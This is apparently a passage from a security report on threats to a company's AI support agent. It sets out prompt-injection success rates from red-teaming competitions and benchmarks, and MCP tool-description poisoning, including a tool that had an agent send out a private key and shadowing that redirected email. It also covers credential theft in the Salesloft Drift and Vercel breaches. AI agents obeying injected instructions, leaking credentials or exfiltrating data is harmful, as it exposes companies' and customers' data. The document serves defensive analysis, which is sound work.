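Criminals have started to use injections too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a similar campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, contained fake invoices for about $88,000 and invented reply chains. They also contained instructions for email agents in text that human readers could not see. These reports show that attackers are trying injections on real inboxes, but controlled tests are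 a better guide to how often agents follow injected instructions.

### Measured success rates

Dziemian and colleagues analysed the most detailed public test, a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute took part in the research. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email, and used it to try to trigger a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of the attack.

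Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded more often against agents that worked through tools (4.8 percent), which most resemble the support agent, than against agents that operated a computer screen (3.1 percent) or wrote code (2.5 percent). An earlier Gray Swan competition produced a similar average. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3 percent.

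Participants in the 2026 study saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed, which real attackers seldom do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. But the rates were also lowered by counting only attacks that the agent concealed in its final reply, even though a company whose records are deleted suffers the loss whether or not the agent mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and only about half of these also passed the check on the final reply.

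The models in that study date from 2025, but several newer tests exist. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures indirect injection across 40 tasks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, from November, tests instructions hidden in documents that a model uses to prepare compliance records. Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive attackers, which change their attacks based on the results. Digital Applied (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5, and the website SuperAlign reproduces its figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

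| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | People attack 13 models and see the agent's responses | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeed |
| *INFUSE* | Benchmark attacks on several model families | 19.6% of attacked runs compromised on average, as judged by a language model |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Injected synthetic documents, five models | 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for GPT-4o, 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B |
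| Digital Applied on Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| SuperAlign on Claude Opus 4.6 | Adaptive attacks on an agent that operates a computer screen, without added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |

A reader can't rank these models by comparing rows, because the attacks, the tasks and the definition of success all differ. The measured rate also depends on the judge. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged 19.6 percent of runs to be compromised, while a rule-based check of the same runs gave 15.4 percent. An average can also hide a weak point. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 followed 10.7 percent of attacks on average, but at most 5 percent in four categories, including attempts to extract data. Some other kind of attack must therefore have worked much more often.

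How often injections succeed also depends heavily on the task. SuperAlign reports a success rate of zero against Opus 4.6 on a constrained coding task after 200 attempts, but attacks on the same model usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a screen. A company should therefore be wary of applying a coding result to an agent that reads mail.

Model providers report steady progress against injection. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic tested injection again for the September system card of Mythos 5.1, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* concludes that resistance to indirect injection has improved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November card has its own section on injection in agents. Because new results appear this often,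 a threat model should record which model version its injection figure belongs to.

OpenAI's tests show why direct and indirect injection need separate failure rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed on direct injection but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and external content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Likewise, a low rate of successful injection in testing does not establish that an agent will resist injection in other settings.

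### How attempts add up

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest rates in Dziemian and colleagues' study.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5% each | At 8.5% each |
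|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | More than 99.9% |
| 500 | 92% | More than 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after 139 attempts. Only hostile messages count as attempts, so a support address that receives thousands of honest emails a day isn't at more risk because of them.

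Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a first-attempt success rate of 17.8 percent against Opus 4.6 would rise to 86 percent after ten attempts, but SuperAlign's figure after 200 is 78.6 percent. One likely reason is that the average mixes scenarios that break easily with others that hardly ever break. The competition results show a similar pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios and broke 13 of them, but they would have broken about 30 if they had spread the attempts evenly and each had a 0.5 percent chance of success.

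Repeating the same text also raises the chance of success less than the formula predicts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an injected but harmless tool call. Resending one prompt gave a 93.6 percent chance of success after ten attempts, compared with the more than 99 percent expected if the attempts were independent.

Other departures from independence favour the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, and on the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. So once somebody has found an attack that works on Opus 4.5, its success rate is much closer to 50 percent than to 0.5 percent. An attacker with an account for the same model can search in private and send the company only the message that worked, so the company's log would show one email instead of hundreds.

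Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken the weak Qwen3 VL model never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would do best to develop attacks on the strongest model available.

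### Fixed and adaptive attackers

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) distinguishes three ways to produce an attack. Static attacks use fixed templates, which defenders can easily filter. Search-based attacks use a second language model to revise the text after each failure, which requires a lot of computation for every target. The third way is to train a model to write injections by rewarding each success. This training often stalls against the leading models, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. OpenAI's GPT-Red, an unreleased model that learned by playing against itself, reportedly overcame this problem.

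A low score may therefore mean that the attacker was weak. Ying and colleagues' results with static templates show how much wording alone can matter. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, six of their templates succeeded against an undefended agent in 2 to 4 percent of cases. A seventh, which presented the injected task as important, succeeded in 45 percent, so a tester who left it out would have called the agent fairly safe.

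*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) examines attackers made of several cooperating models. It finds that highly capable models are especially good at this work, and argues that better models may stay vulnerable because attackers will have better models too. The tests covered four versions of Gemini without their external protections and several open-weight models, so the results don't show how secure a finished product would be. Most adaptive attackers are kept private for fear of misuse, so outsiders can't easily compare providers' figures.

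The same work separates two abilities that ordinary tests combine. A model may resist an injection because it recognises that the text has no authority, or it may follow injected text and refuse only when the requested action looks harmful. A test with a harmless request measures only the first ability. The distinction matters in SaaS applications because harmful actions there often look routine. A model that refuses only harmful-looking actions has little reason to refuse a request to close a support case or mark an email as read.

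### What training and detectors gain

Training has reduced the success of known attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of successful attacks on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16 percent worked, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability alone doesn't explain such differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific reasoning, but their failure rates in the competition were 8.5 and 4.8 percent. The researchers attribute robustness more to a model's family and training than to its general ability. A company can therefore reduce its risk by choosing a resistant model, but it can't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant.

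Training a model to resist injections doesn't guarantee that it will resist them well either. Meta built SecAlign-70B for this purpose, yet it was among the open-weight models that Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust. Instructions in the prompt can help even less. For the small Qwen model, a written warning against injected commands lowered the attack's chance of success after ten attempts only from 99.8 to 99.5 percent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* does not establish that a warning would have as little effect on stronger models.

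A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks text before the agent acts on it. In principle, if a detector catches 95 percent of injections and the model alone would follow 0.5 percent, each attempt has a 0.025 percent chance of success. A hundred attempts then have a 2.5 percent chance, compared with 39 percent without the detector. This calculation also assumes that what fools the detector is independent of what fools the model. An adaptive attacker writes text to fool both, as the EchoLeak researchers did. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

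Detectors also block honest work. Ying and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo and on a set of direct injections.

| Defence | Honest AgentDojo tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Direct attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 2% to 45% | 83% to 97% |
| DeBERTa, a trained detector | 40% | 0% to 4% | 82% to 97% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data | 62.5% | 0% to 1% | 0% to 7% |

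The DeBERTa detector stopped nearly all indirect attacks but hardly affected direct ones, and with it the agent completed fewer than half of its legitimate tasks. Spotlighting did better on both kinds of attack, but the agent again completed considerably fewer legitimate tasks. All of these attacks used fixed templates, so the table probably overstates how well the defences work. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks bypassed defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. In Anthropic's adaptive test of Opus 4.6, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

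Filters that look for suspicious wording are especially easy to evade. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that attackers can keep the meaning and change the language, formatting or characters. A filter must at least examine what the model receives rather than what a person sees on the screen, because injected text can be invisible, as it was in the October invoice emails.

Ying and colleagues' remedy works outside the agent's model, checking each tool call against the user's request without seeing the outside text. Such external controls matter because a company can't count on the agent to report an attack. In *INFUSE*, no model explicitly refused in more than 1 percent of runs, even though most attacks failed. An agent that ignores an injection usually carries on with its task, so staff may never learn that somebody is testing it. A detector that records what it blocks can warn them, even if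 it misses the attack that eventually succeeds.

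## How can a tool's own description attack the agent?

A tool's description enters the support agent's context window before the employee has asked for anything, whereas an email enters only when the agent fetches it. The description also stays there for every task, so an attacker who controls one description can try to influence everything the agent does.

### How a description reaches the model

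Suppose the fictional company connects its support agent to an outside developer's MCP server, which offers a single tool for translating customers' messages. As with any MCP tool, its name, description and schema go into the agent's context window, next to those of the Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and GitHub tools. An attacker can put instructions in the description or in the schema, which can describe each parameter in ordinary language.

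An employee then asks the agent to email a customer. The model processes every tool description in its context window, including the translation tool's, to choose its next call. If that description contains a rule about sending email, the model may apply the rule when it calls the Gmail tool.

The translation tool never runs, so the log contains only an ordinary call to a trusted tool. A gateway that blocked every call to the translation server would not stop the attack if the tool's description was still in the model's context window. MCP gives each server its own connection, but the host merges the text from all of them.

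In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that all eleven pass tool descriptions to the model without checking them. Defences that mark outside text as data, such as spotlighting, often don't help because agents typically load descriptions as privileged context, alongside the company's own instructions, as Song, Dai and Tao (2026) explain in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*.

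When the agent does call the tool, it sends the arguments to whoever runs the server. A hostile description can exploit this by asking for private data as an extra argument. One outside server can thus supply two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, the untrusted content and the means of sending data out, so an agent can leak data through that server even if it never reads a stranger's email.

### Three variants

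Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, gave tool poisoning its name and described three variants.

| Variant | When the hostile text appears | Would a review before approval find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned from the start | Before the company approves the tool | Yes, if the reviewer reads the full description and schema |
| Changed after approval, or "rug pull" | In a later update | No |
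| Redirecting a trusted tool, or "shadowing" | At either time | Only if the text is already there, and only in the hostile server's description |

Invariant Labs demonstrated the first and third variants on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the first experiment, a tool for adding two numbers had a third parameter. The tool's description included instructions for the model to fill this parameter with a configuration file and a private key from the user's computer, and to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The agent read both files and sent them to the server.

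The second experiment used two servers. The trusted server offered a tool for sending email. The hostile server offered another tool for adding numbers, whose description contained a false rule about the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. A security review of the email server would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft (2026) gives a business example of the rug pull. A finance team's agent checks suppliers' bank details using an outside server that the team has approved. A developer later changes the tool's description, but not its name or visible summary. The new description instructs the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next call. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows these instructions. There may be no alert, because the analyst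 has permission to read the invoices and the company has allowed calls to the server.

### How often models obey

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. It used 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and had 1,348 test cases, although Huang and colleagues give the number of cases as 1,312. In each case, the researchers added one poisoned tool to a server's real tools and gave the model a harmless request. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to do the harm.

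Attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective type of attack succeeded 46.7 percent of the time. It changed an argument in a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3 percent of cases.

Wang and colleagues also copied instructions from a test of ordinary indirect injection into tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. On the small model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, the copied instructions succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent for instructions written for descriptions. They probably failed because the model sees a description long before the relevant task, so the description needs to specify when its instruction applies. A company therefore can't use a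 model's failure rate on hostile emails to estimate its failure rate on hostile descriptions.

All the models in *MCPTox* date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 newer or more widely used models. They ran 45 attacks through twelve set-ups (the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain API). Their agents actually executed the tool calls, and a separate server recorded anything that reached the attacker's address.

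| | *MCPTox* | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The model produces a harmful call to a legitimate tool | The agent issues a call that serves the attack, or the attacker's address receives a request |
| Average success | 36.5% | 22.9% |
| Most resistant model | 5.1% (Qwen3-14B without reasoning) | 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Least resistant model | 72.8% (o1-mini) | 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) |

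The planted secret reached the attacker's address in 255 runs, or 2.8 percent of those that gave a verdict. This understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent called one of the hostile server's own tools. Those tools were dummies that recorded the call and sent nothing on, whereas a real attacker's server would have kept whatever the agent put into the call.

In the newer results, more capable models are not consistently easier to poison, although Wang and colleagues concluded that they often are, since they follow instructions better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 failed in less than 2 percent of runs, while the older Sonnet 4.5 failed in 14.5 percent. Mistral's failure rate rose from 21.6 percent for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7 percent for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think the effort each provider puts into safety training matters more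 than a model's size or age.

Their lowest figures need some caution because the attacks came from published techniques, so the models may have seen similar ones in training, and were not adapted to particular models. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

Attack success rates vary similarly for tools that web pages offer to browser agents. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), attacks through tool descriptions succeeded between 0 and 78 percent of the time. The same attack succeeded 78 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 but 38 percent against Claude Opus 4.6.

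### How many servers are suspect?

An attack's success rate measures how often it works once an agent has loaded a hostile description. It is harder to establish how many such descriptions exist. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Hasan and colleagues that found features of tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, or about 104 servers.

The survey relied largely on static analysis, which examines code without running it. It can find text that resembles an attack, but it can't establish that the author meant harm or that a model would follow it. False alarms can also be common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned 14,353 servers and checked a sample of the findings by hand. Only 56 percent were real, although the sample covered seven other kinds of weakness, not tool poisoning. The 5.5 percent is best read as the share of servers that deserve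 a closer look.

Kraishan also examined rug pulls. Of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry with more than one version, 40.6 percent had changed silently, meaning the names stayed the same while a description or destination changed. Most of this is probably ordinary maintenance. But 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name, and the protocol doesn't notify installed clients when this happens. A company that had approved one of these servers could now be sending its data somewhere else.

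The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so a company can only tell whether a tool's description has changed since approval if it kept its own copy.

### Seven clients and four attacks

The MCP client, the program between the server and the model, could in principle stop a hostile description. Huang and colleagues scored tool poisoning among the most severe of their 57 threats, and in November 2025 they tested seven clients against four poisoned tools. The tools tried to read sensitive files, log the user's activity, display a disguised phishing link, and download and run a script. "Partial" means the attack ran with warnings or limits.

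| Client | Model | Files | Logging | Phishing | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Several (default setting) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
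| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 outcomes, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. Cursor followed the hostile text without warning the user. Cline recognised an injection pattern in the file attack and explained the danger to the user. Continue created the phishing link but showed its real address when the user pointed at it. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions when a server registered them, and Cline and Gemini CLI checked them only partially.

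Some safe results had little to do with the client's security. Claude Desktop was safe mainly because its model refused to read the files. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the phishing test because they run in a text terminal, where the agent couldn't create a clickable link.

Huang and colleagues argue that the client matters more than the model, but their design can't separate the two effects. Three clients ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three safe results and one partial. All five unsafe results came from Cursor and Cline, which also used other models. The table would look much the same if the model accounted for most of the difference.

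Another problem with the script test is that Cursor and Cline ran the script when the user explicitly told them to, so their results measure willingness to run unknown code more than obedience to a hidden instruction. Huang and colleagues recommend Claude Desktop and Cline for sensitive work, but on these figures Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code did as well as Claude Desktop and avoided an unsafe result that Cline had.

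Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model in nearly every framework, which allows a cleaner comparison. Nine of their twelve set-ups had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, a far smaller range than between models. The other three differed for mechanical reasons. Pydantic AI, for example, had a rate of 16.6 percent because it rejects a tool with the same name as another, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks before they reached the model. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites another study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in which the software around the model explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results.

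This may not apply to finished products, because a framework is a library, while a client such as Claude Desktop adds its own warnings and approval windows. But for an agent that a company builds itself, the model is the more important choice.

### What approval windows hid

Many clients ask the user to approve a tool call before it runs. This could stop a poisoned tool from stealing data if the user can see what the call contains. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, Cursor asked for approval but showed only a simple summary. Even the expanded view left out the private key the agent was about to send.

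Huang and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem in Claude Desktop and Cline. Both approval windows contained every parameter, but the user had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. An attacker could place the stolen data beyond the visible edge and count on the user to click "Approve" without scrolling. Huang and colleagues still gave Cline's display of parameters a high rating, so that rating doesn't guarantee that a busy employee will see the dangerous part.

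A better window would help most against shadowing. If the support agent's description of a call showed the full recipient address on one line, an employee could notice that a reply to a customer was going to a stranger. It would help less if the hostile description included an instruction for the model to encode the stolen data, which Invariant Labs considers easy, because the employee would then see a string of characters with no obvious meaning.

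### Fixing the definition in place

A client can defend against a rug pull by checking whether a tool's definition has changed since the company approved it. At approval, the client computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's description and schema. It recomputes the hash each time it loads the tool and blocks the tool if the two hashes differ. Invariant Labs proposed this check in 2025. In 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compared successive versions of a description, even though doing so needs no language model and very little computing time.

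Checking a hash of the description would have caught the change to the finance team's tool. The check doesn't help if the description was already malicious when it was approved, and it doesn't cover the code behind the description, which the operator of a remote server can change at any time.

A digital signature also proves who published the definition and that nobody altered it in transit, which protects against impostors. But a dishonest publisher can still sign a hostile description, so a signature is useful only with a list of publishers that the company has reason to trust.

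Under both measures, the company still has to decide whether to accept a change when an honest developer improves a tool. Microsoft advises reviewing changes to a production tool's description as strictly as changes to the agent's own instructions. This takes work, but the amount is limited. The 8,900 servers that Kraishan compared had 37,160 updates in at most a year, or about four each, and not every update changes a tool's description. If the reviewer sees the old and new text side by side, an added paragraph about invoices should stand out.

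Companies will probably have to arrange their own checks on tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, and all five were rejected. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, said of its library, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible, since a company chooses its own servers, but a customer who assumes that some other layer checks the descriptions will be wrong.

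### Checking what a description asks for

A hash shows only that a text has changed. Catching a description that was hostile from the start requires judging its content. The easiest method is a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns, such as a command followed by the name of another tool. Shaikh and Montaruli built one, and it rejected 20 of their 45 attacks. The attacks it missed used a different language, resembled a company policy or were outside the description. The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions, six of them because they sensibly recommended a related tool.

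Language models can also check tool descriptions for attacks, but they have trouble telling an attack from a legitimate instruction from the description alone. Song and colleagues tested several such detectors. One missed 60.7 percent of poisoned tools, and another caught them all but also flagged 91.3 percent of harmless ones.

Their own method, from November 2026, compares the description with the code. A language model first summarises what the code does, without seeing the description. It then checks whether the description contains anything that the summary doesn't support. If the code only adds two numbers, for example, the summary wouldn't support an instruction to fetch a private key. On 503 tools, the best model classified 93.8 percent correctly. It missed about 4 percent of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged about one in eight unpoisoned tools.

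Three-quarters of the tools in that test were poisoned, a far higher share than normal. If 5.5 percent of servers' tools were poisoned, as in the survey, a company that checked 1,000 tools would correctly flag about 53 and wrongly flag about 120. Staff would have to review all the flagged tools, which is feasible before approval but too slow for an agent that adds tools as it works.

The method also relies on the code being harmless, so it isn't designed for a tool like MITRE's example, whose code secretly copies each email to an attacker. Song and colleagues did not test the method on code in which an attacker has written comments to mislead the model that summarises it.

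Some clients reduce the number of descriptions in the context window by having a separate model, called a router, pick the tools for each task. The router has to read the descriptions first, so an attacker can target it instead. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a small test in which a description containing an instruction to always choose its tool succeeded in all 39 tasks, while two milder wordings never did. A company can remove that risk by deciding in advance which tools are available for each kind of task.

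A company can't compare a tool's description with its code when many of the servers it connects to its SaaS applications run on someone else's machines and reveal only their tool definitions. It can read those definitions, keep a hash of them and decide whether it trusts the operator, but it can't verify what the tools do with the data they receive.

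## What happens when an agent's credentials are stolen?

A thief who copies one of the support agent's tokens can use it from another computer without involving the agent, so even a model that resists every prompt injection can't stop the thief from using it.

### Five places where credentials sit

The support agent needs a credential for each of its four providers, and its harness needs another to call the model. Copies can end up in several places.

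| Place | What it may hold | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's token store | Refresh tokens and API keys for many customers | An intruder breaks into the vendor's systems |
| The harness and its configuration files | API keys and passwords, often in plain text | Someone uploads the file to a code repository, malware copies it, or a backup includes it |
| Environment variables, the settings a system passes to a program when it starts | Keys for databases and other services | Anyone who can inspect the program's container or hosting account can read them |
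| The context window | Passwords in fetched mail or code, or a key that a tool returned | The model repeats them in a reply or a tool call, or the harness saves them in a log |
| The execution host, the machine on which the agent's tools run | Temporary credentials for the company's cloud account | An injection or a software flaw lets an attacker request them from inside the machine |

When a company buys an agent from a vendor, the vendor usually stores the company's tokens. Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025), in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, studied plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to other companies' security products. Microsoft stores customers' credentials for those products on its servers. Of the plugins examined, 75 percent supported API keys, 20 percent a username and password, and only 5 percent OAuth. API keys often stay valid for a long time, so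 a thief may be able to use one months after copying it.

Agents that run on an employee's computer often read their credentials from a local file. Winterford and colleagues found that the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and the code editor VS Code were readable by every user of the same machine. Malware that steals passwords already searches the folders where such applications keep their files. The researchers also cite a scan by the security company GitGuardian, which found at least one secret in each of 202 code repositories from an MCP server registry, 5.2 percent of those scanned. Running a server in a container doesn't hide credentials stored in environment variables, because a standard inspection command displays them. The MCP server of Auth0, an identity service, is safer because it keeps credentials in the Mac's built-in password store and removes them when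 the administrator signs out.

Keeping credentials out of the context window, as OpenAI advises, protects the agent's own tokens but not the passwords that customers and staff have typed into emails, support cases and code. The agent will fetch some of these passwords during ordinary work, and they then pass through the harness, its logs and the model provider.

### Why a password reset may not lock the thief out

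Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so whoever holds one can use it. Suppose a thief copies the support agent's Salesforce access token and refresh token on Monday, and the employee who approved the connection changes their password on Tuesday. The access token soon expires, but on Wednesday the thief sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token. The server checks that the employee's consent still stands but doesn't require the password. A second login factor, such as a code on a phone, doesn't stop the thief either, because the exchange involves no login.

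The OAuth standard normally requires an application that runs on a server to identify itself with its own secret when it uses a refresh token, so a thief who finds only the refresh token in a log may be unable to renew access. But the vendor's servers need both the token and the secret, so an intruder on those servers may well find both.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists surviving password changes as a general property of OAuth tokens, but providers make exceptions. According to Google's developer documentation, a refresh token with Gmail scopes stops working when the user changes their password. For the support agent, a password reset could therefore end the thief's access to Gmail but leave the Salesforce token valid. A service account has no employee password to reset. The threat model should record what invalidates a token at each provider.

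The theft is also hard for the company to detect. When a thief calls Salesforce directly, the call bypasses the harness, so the harness doesn't record it. Only Salesforce's own log can show the request, and there it appears under the name of an application the company approved.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales, owned by Salesloft, that customers can connect to Salesforce and other services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) describes how attackers, whom Google tracks as UNC6395, used Drift's OAuth tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The tokens let the attackers query many companies' Salesforce systems directly, so they did not need to influence Drift's model. They counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported large volumes of data.

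CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* explains how the theft spread. According to Google investigator Tyler McLellan, a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. They then automated the export for each target. Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure counts organisations the attackers could have reached, not confirmed thefts, and Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers".

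The attackers mainly used the customer records to look for more credentials. Larsen and colleagues report that they searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon Web Services access keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are likely to contain such credentials because people often paste in their settings when they want help with a fault. A company could therefore lose control of a cloud account that it had never connected to Drift. At the end of August, Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its current investigations, but the export had ended less than two weeks earlier.

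On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Google said the attacks stopped then. The attackers had deleted their query jobs but not the logs, so customers could still investigate what data had been stolen.

Salesloft initially indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration. On 9 August, they had used those tokens to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's suite of office applications for companies. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. If the fictional company had bought its support agent from a vendor, a similar break-in could expose Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and GitHub together, so the company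 should plan to replace all four credentials even if only one provider reports a theft.

### Context.ai and Vercel, 2026

In 2026, attackers reached the hosting company Vercel's systems through the AI company Context.ai, even though Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. Salesloft's customers, by contrast, had chosen to connect Drift.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About February | Malware on a Context.ai employee's computer copies credentials |
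| March | An attacker enters Context.ai's AWS environment and probably takes users' OAuth tokens |
| March to April | The attacker uses one token to get into a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, and moves on to Vercel's internal systems |
| 19 April | Both companies publish statements |
| 16 October | Vercel declares its remedial work complete |

Trend Micro first reported that the intrusion began in June 2024 and lasted 22 months. On 21 April it corrected the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. It also withdrew the suggestion that customers' secrets had been exposed across the whole platform.

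According to its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai released a consumer office suite in June 2025 with agents that could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed this. A threat model covering only the agents Vercel had bought would have left out the agents in this suite.

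According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached an internal environment and decrypted environment variables belonging to a limited subset of Vercel's customers. A later review found a small number of further affected accounts. Customers had not marked these variables as sensitive, a setting that Trend Micro says developers had to turn on for each variable. Many such variables are credentials for other systems, such as a database or a payment service. Trend Micro estimates that a single project commonly has 10 to 30 variables.

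Context.ai noticed the March intrusion at the time. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut down the AWS environment, but the shutdown could not invalidate tokens that the attacker had already copied. Context.ai recognised the token theft only in April, with information from Vercel.

One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned them even earlier, on 10 April, about a leaked API key that the customer said had existed only at Vercel. That was nine days before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro notes that this is a single report, and it doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the break-in then. It is still a good reason for security teams to act on such warnings at once.

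### AgentCore: from an injection to a cloud account

An attacker can also get a credential by asking the agent for it. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a demonstration that Zenity published on 8 October 2026 about Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents.

Each agent on AgentCore runs in its own small virtual machine, where a service gives out temporary credentials for the agent's role, an AWS identity with a set of permissions. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a tool for web requests. In an ordinary chat, they asked it to fetch its credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. This was a direct prompt injection, so an outsider could have tried it on any public agent with a suitable tool.

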